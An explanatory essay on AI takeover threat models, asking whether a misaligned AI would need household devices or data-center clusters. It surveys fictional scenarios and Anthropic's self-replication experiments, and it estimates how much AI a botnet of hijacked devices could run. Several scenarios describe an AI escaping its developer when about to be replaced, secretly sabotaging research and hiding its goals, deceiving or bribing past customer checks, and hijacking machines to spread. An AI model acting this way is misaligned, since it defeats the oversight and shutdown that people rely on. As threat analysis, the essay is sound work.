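# Ordinary computers or AI data centers: which would a misaligned AI need to control for a takeover?

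## What is the disagreement about?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or many copies of it, gains power that people can no longer take back. Writers on the subject mostly mean a takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to get a better score is misaligned in a small way. Because an AI needs computers to run on, people who model a takeover have to say which ones it would need to control. Some say ordinary computers, and others say AI data centers.

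One answer is that the AI would need to control ordinary machines. An endpoint is a device at the edge of a network, such as a laptop, an office PC, a phone, a router or a TV box. There are billions of endpoints, and many have poor security. On this view, nobody can switch off an AI that is present on a large share of them, because there is no single building to cut off from power and copies that survive a cleanup can spread again. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made a similar argument about malware that would carry an AI model from device to device. It said such malware would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off", according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*. A month earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents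 might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*.

The other answer is GPU clusters. A GPU cluster is a group of thousands of AI chips in a data center, with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. OpenAI and Google train their largest models on such clusters. People who hold this view see a takeover as a contest of planning, research and engineering, and expect the side that can do far more of this work to win. Amodei also supplied the view's best-known phrase, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) used as a title. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* reports Amodei's forecast that each AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

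Holden Karnofsky worked through a version of the arithmetic in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. The training computation would therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever had the hardware to train the system could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which Karnofsky put at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough, and he chose them for an AI that arrives around 2036. The argument depends mainly on the ratio between them. If training takes vastly more computation than running a copy, the owner of a training cluster can also run an enormous workforce.

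Amodei appears under both headings, which suggests that the two views don't belong to two fixed groups. Taking over ordinary computers and taking over data centers can also be stages of one plan. The Indian Express article *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* describes a path Anthropic sketched in which a swarm of agents first builds a network of hijacked devices, then breaks into data centers to speed up its growth.

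In a middle case, the AI rents or steals data-center capacity in many small pieces. It would then have better hardware than household computers, without controlling any one large cluster.

Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the form AI replication will take is uncertain. It might be a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a model that quickly breaks into data centers, or one that tricks people out of computing credits.

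### Why a large model does not fit on a household device

A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers called model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running a trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word.

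To produce each token, the hardware multiplies numbers representing the text so far by the model's weights, layer by layer. The weights have to stay in fast memory because reading them from a disk for every token would be extremely slow. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At two bytes per weight, that is about 1,490 gigabytes. The cheap TV boxes in Anthropic's experiments had 4 gigabytes of memory each, which is a lot for such devices, but the model needs about 370 times as much.

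Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight in half a byte, which lowers its quality somewhat, but GLM-5.2 would still need about 370 gigabytes, the entire memory of more than 90 such boxes. Some models also use only part of their weights for any one token. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, for example, uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion. This greatly reduces calculation but saves very little memory, because the part in use changes from token to token and the rest must stay available.

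An AI that wanted to use small devices anyway could use sharding, which splits one model across several machines that are each too small to hold it. Anthropic's researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B this way, very slowly, on 15 TV boxes. Each machine does its share of the calculation and passes the result on, and the next token cannot start until the current one is finished. The links inside a GPU cluster are fast enough that this adds little delay, but over ordinary internet connections between homes, the delays add up.

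John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, relies on this gap when he calls an AI takeover of the internet unlikely anytime soon. Today's smart models "require massive data centers just to run them", he said in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, and few places in the world could host one. His objection is strong against a scenario in which a frontier model runs on TV boxes, but weaker if a smaller model is capable enough for a takeover, and the size of the smallest such model keeps changing.

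### How concentrated the large machines are

Researchers compare quantities of AI hardware in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 data-center chip. A chip that does twice as many operations per second counts as two. The research institute Epoch AI converts between chips using their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic and warns that real performance depends on the task. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

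Anthropic estimated that a network of two million hijacked devices, used entirely for inference, would supply about 40 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for Google's holdings is about 125,000 times as large. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure is based on the measured speed of one small model and Epoch AI's on the chips' specifications, but no plausible correction would account for the difference.

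Five companies own most of the chips, but they keep them in many buildings and rent much of the capacity to others. The companies best known for frontier models, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is less than a fifth of the world total that Google's share implies. An AI that held "a few clusters" could therefore have an enormous workforce while people kept most of the world's chips.

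### Computing power, reach and survival

Much of the dispute comes from treating computers as useful to an AI in only one way. A computer can give an AI three different things, and a machine that provides a lot of one may provide little of the others.

Computing power is what the AI thinks with. A GPU cluster has a great deal of it and a TV box almost none.

Reach means the accounts, data and connections to other systems that someone gains by controlling a machine. An accountant's laptop is a poor place to run a model, but it may be logged in to the company's bank. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices under common control, show that reach can matter on a large scale even when each device has little computing power. In 2016 criminals used a botnet called Mirai, made up largely of routers, cameras and similar devices, to disrupt Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites by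 name. Amazon, Reddit and Twitter went offline for many users. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that security researchers had thought such devices useless to an attacker.

However, an AI does not have to hijack machines to have reach. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats a definition of powerful AI from an earlier essay. Under that definition, the AI has every interface available to a person working remotely, including internet access. An AI in a data center might have wide reach because its operators gave it the accounts it needed for its work.

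The remaining item is survival, meaning that the AI can keep running on a machine after people try to remove it. For this, having many machines in many places matters more than having fast ones. A worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, can reinfect a device that its owner has just cleaned if the owner hasn't fixed the original weakness. Anthropic uses the term "weight-based replicator" for an AI version of this, malware that spreads model weights and the software to run them. For example, a program could enter a TV box, fetch a small model and start it there, and the model would then work out how to enter the next one. Bailey finds the comparison with a worm misleading when the model is sharded. This is a reasonable objection, because a shard cannot run the model on its own, and losing a few devices can stop a whole copy until others replace them.

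People often use "survival" to mean both secrecy, which is going unnoticed, and survivability, which is resisting removal once noticed. Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices, was hardly secret, since it briefly ranked above Google in a chart of top websites, according to Cybernews. But removing it would mean cleaning up a huge number of separately owned devices. Karnofsky imagined the reverse, in which AIs appear to be hard at work for a company while using its servers as their headquarters. These AIs would have secrecy but very little survivability, because the company could shut them down as soon as it found out.

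Researchers who test AI systems already distinguish between some of these abilities. *RepliBench*, a set of tests for autonomous replication by Black, Stickland and colleagues, treats obtaining resources, stealing model weights, copying onto new hardware and persisting there as separate skills. An AI could be good at getting onto a machine but bad at staying there.

The two camps are often answering different questions. Defenders of the endpoint view stress survival and, to a lesser degree, reach, while defenders of the data-center view stress computing power. The more careful defenders of the data-center view concede the point about survival. Karnofsky wrote that if the AIs' hostility became obvious, humans could shut down the "few concentrated areas where most of the servers are", so in his scenario the AIs need a headquarters safe from shutdown before they can win. Thickstun, who is sceptical,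 also grants that a model which kept popping up in other countries could get "really out of hand", but he disputes that enough machines exist that could run it.

### What "decisive" can mean

Both camps call their preferred machines decisive, and the word has at least three meanings.

A resource is necessary if no takeover could succeed without it. A single credible route that avoids the resource is enough to refute a claim of necessity, so published takeover scenarios are a good place to test such claims. In one story from Jacob Steinhardt's *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives*, an AI hacks into machines with GPUs to run more copies of itself, although the largest data centers are heavily secured. If an AI could take over from that position, it would not need to seize the largest clusters. The same would be true if it could take over using rented or stolen capacity. The endpoint view faces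 a similar test over the non-computing uses of ordinary machines, because an AI in a data center might be able to get all the reach it needs without hijacking anything.

A resource may instead be sufficient, meaning that an AI that controlled it could get everything else it needed. This is a much stronger claim. For endpoints, whether it is true depends on how much AI can run on household devices and how far an AI can spread through office and server networks. For clusters, it depends on what millions of extra copies of the AI could do before anyone cut the power.

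The remaining meaning is the defenders': the decisive resource is the one whose loss would end the attempt. Evidence on detection and removal bears on this, as does the choice of where to put monitoring. A resource can be necessary at one stage without being decisive in this sense later. For example, an AI might need its developer's cluster to plan an escape, then copy its weights elsewhere, so that shutting down the cluster a week later would not end the attempt. In its purest form, the endpoint view is that once an AI has spread far enough, there is no resource whose loss would stop it. That could be true of an AI too weak to take over anything, and the data-center view could still be right about what the same AI would need in order to win.

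## What do published takeover scenarios have the AI seize first?

The idea that an AI might grow by taking over other people's computers predates today's chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed hacking among the skills that could make an AI very powerful, partly because the AI could use it to take computing power over the internet. Later writers developed the idea into detailed scenarios with dates and numbers of machines. They disagree about what the AI would take first, often because they make different assumptions about whether people would catch it.

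### Hijacked computers

Jacob Steinhardt's stories feature a hypothetical successor to GPT-4 with superhuman hacking skills and human-level planning. In one of them, a user leaves it collecting facts about physics for several weeks. Collecting information becomes its overriding drive, and it breaks into machines with GPUs so that it can run more copies of itself and collect faster. It ends up with thousands of copies, either in smaller data centers or on huge botnets. It also breaks into surveillance cameras and messaging servers for more information. When it realizes that people will try to shut it down, it attacks power grids, communication networks and defense systems.

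Steinhardt argues that delay favors the AI. Every day that nobody defeats it, it can hack more computers, which give it more thinking power for further hacking. The argument only works if the AI gains machines faster than people can clean them, which he more or less assumes by making it a superhuman hacker.

He did check whether the hardware exists. He estimated that one copy working at human speed would need at most 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^18 operations per second would run 2,500 copies. Together, they could do nearly 50 years of work in a week. That much computing power is easier to find in a data center. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had at least 3,500 H100s when he wrote, and 30 percent of them would have been enough.

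A botnet would need far more raw computing power, because most copies of the AI would have to be split across several computers. The systems engineers Steinhardt consulted expected this to leave only about a thousandth of the computing power usable, which raises the target to 10^21 operations per second. Steinhardt supposed that by 2030 a botnet of 10 million computers might include 3 million with good AI accelerators, which would supply a little under 10^20 operations per second. On those figures, an AI would have to hijack about 110 million computers to match roughly a thousand H100s.

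Criminals have built botnets that approach this in number of machines but not in computing power. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes one that grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to more than 10 million two years later, and another, ResHydra, with an estimated tens of millions of machines. But a TV device has no accelerator comparable to the one Steinhardt had in mind. He estimated that Smominru, a botnet criminals used to mine cryptocurrency, could perform 3 × 10^16 operations per second, about the same as 30 H100s.

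He explains that it would have been simpler to have the AI hack its own data center, where it could run millions of copies and have an overwhelming advantage. He decided against this because large data centers have many safeguards and the AI would struggle to do it unnoticed. Instead, his AI hijacks worse computers that are less well guarded.

In another of Steinhardt's stories, the AI takes over only ordinary devices. A government uses an AI for a cyberattack and trains it to make smaller versions of itself that fit whatever computers it breaks into. The training damages the restrictions on some copies, which spread indiscriminately, soon outnumber the rest, and infect a large share of the world's computers and smartphones. People try to rebuild, but the AI keeps finding new ways in, even into fully patched devices, and humanity permanently loses the use of digital technology.

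Steinhardt thought this scenario more plausible than the one about physics facts. He assumes that a copy of the AI could be small enough to run on a phone and still clever enough to keep beating the people who repair phones. A security researcher he consulted was very unsure how large a botnet could get, and thought that infecting a large fraction of computers might now be impossible. The outcome also differs from most ideas of a takeover, because the AI wrecks the digital world but its only goal is to copy itself, and it has no further use for what it has taken.

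### A billion devices and one supercomputer

The most ambitious use of ordinary devices is in Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). An experimental model escapes from a technology company during training and copies itself to a single cloud server. The model, which comes to think of itself as "Clippy", does not know whether the company has noticed. If it has, the company could destroy Clippy by shutting down that one server, so Clippy decides to grow quickly instead of hiding.

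Clippy steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency and spends it on cloud GPUs at 50 million dollars an hour. The chips are too scattered and poorly connected to be useful for training a new model from scratch, but they are good for searching because each can try out ideas without waiting for the others. The search finds a flaw in the Linux operating system, which Clippy uses to take over about a billion of the more powerful devices that run it.

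The devices give Clippy computing power and a way to survive. Gwern notes that old worms never quite disappear from the internet, because some machine is always infected. But even with a billion devices, Clippy looks for better hardware. It breaks into an experimental supercomputer with 500 terabytes of very fast memory and makes it a headquarters. The machine can run only a few copies of Clippy, but it runs them extremely fast.

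Meanwhile most of the devices train a much larger successor. Gwern concedes that this would normally take a botnet so long that people would shut it down first, so he has Clippy discover a training method that cuts decades of work to days. Without that discovery, the devices would be enough to keep Clippy running but not to train the successor that wins.

His arithmetic also leaves out the computing power lost to slow connections. Clippy's original training used 4,096 chips for one day, and each chip was worth at least eight ordinary devices, so the training took about 33,000 device-days. Half a billion devices working for a week provide 3.5 billion device-days, or roughly 100,000 times as much. The largest human project in the story is about 100 times the size of Clippy's original training, so the botnet has about 1,000 times the computing power of that project. If slow connections wasted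 as much as Steinhardt's engineers expected, Clippy would have only about as much usable computing power as the human project.

The loss would be much smaller for work a device can do alone, sending back the results later, such as playing a practice game or testing an idea, than for updating one enormous model that a billion devices share.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* raised another objection, finding it somewhat implausible that a lone engineer would train Clippy in a world without many specialized models of similar size. A model of that size trained only to find security flaws would find them better than Clippy could, so defenders who had one might well find the Linux flaw first.

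### Staying in the developer's data center

In the best-known recent scenario, the AI doesn't hack anything at first. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models increasingly do its research. Early in 2027, its safety team finds that if a model called Agent-2 escaped, it could probably survive outside the company by hacking into AI servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. The story leaves open whether Agent-2 could achieve much there in the following weeks.

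By September a much stronger model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is working against OpenBrain, the company that built it. It doesn't try to escape, and Kokotajlo and colleagues see no reason why it would. It already has 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human thinking speed on hardware that OpenBrain pays for, and OpenBrain has put it in charge of cybersecurity. If Agent-4 keeps the company's trust, it will design the next model, Agent-5, and can make that model loyal to itself. Escaping would put these advantages at risk and leave Agent-4 running on worse computers.

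The argument is convincing as long as the trust lasts, but in the story Agent-4 nearly loses that trust. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model. *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. American officials have also agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. Agent-4 therefore has enormous computing power but is unlikely to survive a shutdown, so its takeover depends on its secrecy and on the committee's willingness to take a chance.

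In Alvin Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, Agent-4 discovers that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model, and it escapes. Leaving makes sense for Agent-4 only once it is about to lose access to OpenBrain's better machines. Ånestrand expected it to then keep quiet, to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of GPUs, and build Agent-5 outside OpenBrain's data centers.

An AI might also escape onto the internet while continuing to run at its developer. In Ånestrand's summary of *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a model called U3 copies itself onto the internet without anyone noticing, while the original keeps running at its developer. Most of U3's improvement happens there, so the escaped copies need little computing power.

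The scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also begins inside a developer's cluster. The developer sets its AI, Sable, to work overnight on hard mathematics problems using 200,000 GPUs, and Sable does its crucial thinking during that run. It later gets copies of itself out of the company. It then releases an engineered disease, and people give it more computing power because they need its help with treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that an AI trained by current methods would end up with goals nobody chose, but they offer this route to takeover only as an illustration and expect a real superintelligence to find a better one.

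Steinhardt's story about business competition goes further in this direction. A company's AI designs cheap household robots with a hidden weapon, and people buy hundreds of millions of them. The AI then has a machine in most homes without having broken into any.

### Renting

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is an alternative to *AI 2027* in which AIs spread on rented cloud computers. Someone releases the weights of a model that can copy and maintain itself on these machines. Many people then set it loose, often with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. The AIs spend most of their income on more computing power. There are about 100,000 copies by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027.

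In Ånestrand's timeline, 70 percent of the copies work only to make money, 20 percent work on cyberwarfare for governments, and 3 percent have destructive aims. The copies have no common plan, and most are not trying to take over anything. They also lack the computing power to improve themselves much.

The AIs' strength is that they are hard to remove. Governments can and do shut down individual copies, but removing them all would require closing most of the world's data centers, which governments cannot afford because paying customers use them too. Governments therefore make cloud companies check who their customers are. Many of the AIs get past the checks by hacking, bribing or deceiving people, and some cloud companies oppose the checks because the AIs are good customers.

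Ånestrand's scenario has dates that readers can check. Its timeline has the number of copies nearing 100,000 in October 2026. That month, Anthropic was warning that self-replication across the internet might still be months away, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Cloud companies have not had to deal with that many copies, though Ånestrand may only have been early.

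### The warnings of 2026

Amodei's warning about a "persistent botnet" came after an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes at length, he stressed that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that a more capable swarm with no worse motives could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could grow as AI became more powerful.

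He presented this as a worry about what a swarm "could be capable of", and he didn't specify in the passage what the hijacked machines would do. They might run the AI themselves, or they might only follow orders from models in a data center, as the devices in an ordinary botnet follow orders from a criminal's server. In the second case, defenders could leave the botnet without its intelligence by cutting off the data center.

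Anthropic's post the following month was about devices that run the AI themselves. Global News reports that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the separate tasks of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post and did not think running a small model on cheap TVs amounted to a security crisis.

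Jeffrey Ladish makes a stronger claim about survival, that people could not shut down a misaligned AI able to copy itself between machines. He directs Palisade Research, a group that has tested whether AI models can do this. In Ånestrand's timeline, by contrast, governments fail to remove the AIs because the sacrifice would be too great, not because they are unable to. They might accept that sacrifice if the AIs were about to take over. Ladish's claim is more convincing for an AI that runs on a billion household devices than for one that needs data-center hardware, because far fewer places can host a large model.

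### How much weight the stories can bear

A scenario's author can always give the AI one more skill, so the AI's victory is not evidence that a real AI would win. Writing out the steps can still show that one of them is harder than it looked. Steinhardt found this with hacking and biological weapons, and he moderately lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as a result. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. These are good ways to learn how a committee might behave, but they cannot establish how many computers an AI could hijack. The scenario's timeline is also fast. Scott Alexander, a co-author, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

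The scenarios count against the claim that an AI must seize a large cluster by force, since an AI that already works in one doesn't need to. They give less support to the idea that ordinary devices would be enough. Gwern's AI needs an extraordinary discovery to turn its botnet into a winning system, and Steinhardt's self-copying cyberweapon does a great deal of damage without taking control of anything.

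| Scenario | First target | Later targets | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, physics facts | Machines with GPUs, in smaller data centers or botnets | Cameras, messaging servers, power grids, defense systems | Run more copies, gather information, prevent shutdown |
| Steinhardt, cyberattack | Computers of the government's chosen target | A large share of all computers and phones | Make more copies |
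| Steinhardt, business competition | None; it works for its company | Household robots that people buy | Eliminate competitors |
| Gwern | One cloud server | Rented GPUs, a billion devices, an experimental supercomputer | Survive and train a successor |
| *AI 2027* | None; it stays in its developer's data centers | Control of the next model's design | Gain power without losing trust |
| Ånestrand's timeline | Rented cloud computers | More rented computers | Mostly earn money and make copies |
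| Yudkowsky and Soares | None; it starts in its developer's cluster | Computers outside the company, then capacity that people give it | Escape its developer's control and gain power |
| Amodei's warning | Not specified | Machines across the whole internet | Not specified |

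## How much AI could hijacked household devices run?

Scenario writers had to guess how much AI a household botnet could run. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, bought some devices and measured how much AI they could run. Its report "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter" (12 October 2026) shows that cheap TV boxes can run very little. PCs could run far more, so a botnet's capacity depends heavily on which devices the AI hijacks.

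### What Anthropic tested

*Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, on volny.centrum.cz, describes a report that breaks replication into five steps. A model finds a target device, gains the ability to run programs on it, copies its weights and software there, starts inference, and tries to repeat the process from the new device. Anthropic tested parts of this sequence in separate experiments.

To find out what household hardware could run, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 18 words a minute, which is roughly the speed of handwriting. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act, and 10,000 tokens would take the boxes about seven hours.

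Another experiment tested whether a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware, which is often difficult because different chips need different software. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types. The machines included a small Nvidia circuit board, Macs, a gaming PC, and data-center chips from Google and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. The model did better when it could read notes left by earlier copies. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that its success rate rose from 45 percent to 84 percent by the fifth generation. The Czech account gives a range of 61 to 84 percent for copies with notes. Only the notes changed between generations, not the model's weights.

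To test whether an AI agent could spread between devices, Anthropic built a private network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. It placed the agent on one device and left a maintenance connection open without a password, so breaking in was trivial. With GLM-5.2 directing it, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. The weaker models could send a larger model requests for help, but they sent no useful ones.

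GLM-5.2 was far too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on each one instead of a copy of itself. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) complains that the alarming version of the story came from combining unconnected experiments. The complaint is fair, because no model running on TV boxes spread to more TV boxes in any of them. GLM-5.2 could manage the whole process, but the models small enough to fit on the devices couldn't. Anthropic said that no fully autonomous replicator exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

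Anthropic estimated that Qwen3.5-9B running on TV boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host, and that Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours. The estimates combine the number of tokens the models used in the set-up experiments with the speed of the boxes. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma's time corresponds to between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. Conventional malware can start working within seconds on the kinds of device its programmers expected.

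Anthropic wrote that such a replicator might have "a doubling time of days", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, one copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings, or 50 to 106 days. This assumes that every copy keeps finding vulnerable boxes and that one set-up is enough for all 15 boxes in a group. If Gemma had to spend 71 hours on every box, each doubling would take more than six weeks and the same growth about two years. Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take around 6,300 agent-years. That total is right, but a growing population would share the work, so the figure is a poor guide to when the AI would finish.

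### Two million boxes and 40 chips

Anthropic also estimated what a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run if all its devices were like these boxes. Kimwolf peaked at more than two million devices, according to Tom's Hardware. At 15 boxes per model, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B. Each copy produces 0.39 tokens per second, for a total of 52,000. Anthropic equated this with roughly 40 H100s, which implies about 1,300 tokens per second for each H100. An AI would therefore have to hijack about 50,000 TV boxes to match one H100. Buying that many new would cost $2.75 million.

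The true figure is probably lower than 40, because a data-center chip can work on many requests at once, reading each weight from memory once and using it for all of them. An H100 serving a model of this size to many users can produce well over 1,300 tokens per second, so the boxes are worth less by comparison.

The 15 boxes were also on one local network, where a message takes about 1 millisecond. Boxes in different homes would wait much longer for each other. At 0.39 tokens per second, each token takes 2.56 seconds. If every box holds a few of the model's layers and passes its result to the next, each token requires 15 hand-offs. If a message between two homes takes 50 milliseconds, the hand-offs add 0.75 seconds per token, the speed falls to 0.30 tokens per second, and the fleet is equivalent to about 31 H100s. At 100 milliseconds per message, it is equivalent to about 25.

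Speed falls further if the boxes split the work within each layer, because they must then exchange results many times per token. In a model with 30 layers and two exchanges per layer, a delay of 50 milliseconds per exchange would add three seconds per token and more than halve the speed.

People also unplug TV boxes, and internet connections fail. If each box is available 95 percent of the time, and failures are independent, all 15 are available at once only 46 percent of the time. An AI could keep spare copies of each piece of the model, but it would then need more boxes for the same output. It would also need more if the boxes had less memory than the 4 gigabytes in Anthropic's boxes, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury for devices this cheap.

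Forty H100s would be of little use in a research race against a company that owns hundreds of thousands, but they might be enough for crime. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organization RAND, estimated how much computing power disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modeled on historical cases would need. He assumed the campaigns would use models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Ten V100s, an Nvidia data-center chip first sold in 2017, would provide more computing power than his highest estimate for any of the campaigns. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully.

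A botnet also doesn't need a copy of the model for every 15 devices. Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that a real AI botnet might install only a small coordination tool on most machines, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Anthropic also accepts that not every hijacked machine would need to host a model. Ordinary code could handle routine work, and a model could be used only when something unexpected happened. The equivalent of a few H100s might then be enough to keep a very large botnet running.

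### Laptops and gaming PCs

TV boxes are among the worst computers an AI could hijack. Memory speed gives a rough estimate of how much better a PC would be. A computer has to read the weights in use from memory for every token, so the speed of its memory limits how many tokens it can produce per second. Gemma4-26B-A4B uses 4 billion weights for each token, which take up 2 gigabytes at half a byte each.

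The memory in a recent office laptop can supply about 90 gigabytes per second, which limits the laptop to about 45 tokens per second. Real programs run slower than this limit, and 20 tokens per second is a reasonable guess. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 500 tokens per second. Other delays matter more at that speed, so 150 is a cautious guess.

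The whole model takes up about 13 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so it fits easily on the graphics card. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could barely hold it alongside the operating system, and the owner would probably notice, so the comparison below uses a laptop with 32 gigabytes. For the H100, it uses the speed that Anthropic's estimate implies, 1,300 tokens per second.

| Hardware | Tokens per second per machine | Machines per H100-equivalent | Time to produce 100,000 tokens |
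|---|---|---|---|
| TV box, in a group of 15 | 0.026, measured | 50,000 | 71 hours for the group |
| Office laptop with 32 GB of memory | About 20, estimated | 65 | 1.4 hours |
| Gaming PC with a 24 GB card | About 150, estimated | 9 | 11 minutes |

On these estimates, about 350 gaming PCs could match two million TV boxes. The estimate for gaming PCs may be too low, because an H100's memory is only a little over three times as fast as an RTX 4090's. Three or four RTX 4090s might therefore match one H100 when handling many requests at once.

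The average device in a botnet is therefore a poor guide to how much AI the botnet could run. If one in every thousand machines in a botnet of two million were a gaming PC of this kind, those 2,000 PCs would supply about 230 H100-equivalents, nearly six times as much as an entire fleet of TV boxes. A million such PCs would supply about 115,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 2 percent of the computing power Epoch AI estimates Google owned at the end of 2025. That would be a lot of computing power for any work that fits on one graphics card.

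An AI would have trouble collecting a million PCs with 24-gigabyte graphics cards. These cards are expensive, and most PCs don't have one. The largest botnets consist mainly of devices such as TV boxes because these are easy to break into, whereas PCs usually get automatic security updates. Bailey expects that even misbehaving AI agents will "have a hard time if they're up against hardened devices".

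Steinhardt estimated that a botnet of 10 million computers would have the usable power of only about 100 H100s, after a thousandfold loss from splitting models between machines. A device that can fit a whole model on one accelerator avoids that loss.

Splitting a model between computers over the internet wastes a larger share of a fast computer's capacity than of a slow one's. If each message between devices adds 50 milliseconds, a TV box loses less than a quarter of its speed because it is already so slow. A gaming PC that generates 150 tokens per second takes only about 7 milliseconds per token. If two such PCs in different homes shared a model and exchanged two messages per token, their combined speed would fall to about 9 tokens per second.

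So the size of the model that can replicate itself matters a great deal. GLM-5.2 would need at least 16 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, even if compressed to about 370 gigabytes. Sixteen PCs with one such card each could run it much better on a fast local network in one office than in different homes.

### How soon a small model could replicate

Small models are improving quickly. Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell by a factor of about ten in a year.

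The leaderboard's highest average was 52 percent, so the trend describes middling performance on these tests. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to score well without making them much more useful. Answering test questions is also rather different from replication, which requires a long series of actions on a computer.

Anthropic projected that models with up to 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On Puri's trend of a tenfold reduction per year, the roughly 25-fold reduction from GLM-5.2's 744 billion weights to 30 billion would take 17 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so a model with 30 billion weights would catch up in about November 2027. Chris Canal, chief executive of EquiStamp, a company that evaluates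 AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry seriously around summer 2027, though he thought Anthropic might know more than he does.

A model with 30 billion weights would still need a group of TV boxes. To run on a single box with 4 gigabytes of memory, a model could have only around 3 billion weights. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) estimates that a model of that size needs just under 3 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. At Puri's rate, a model that small would match GLM-5.2 in late 2028, if the trend lasted that long and so much ability could fit into so few weights.

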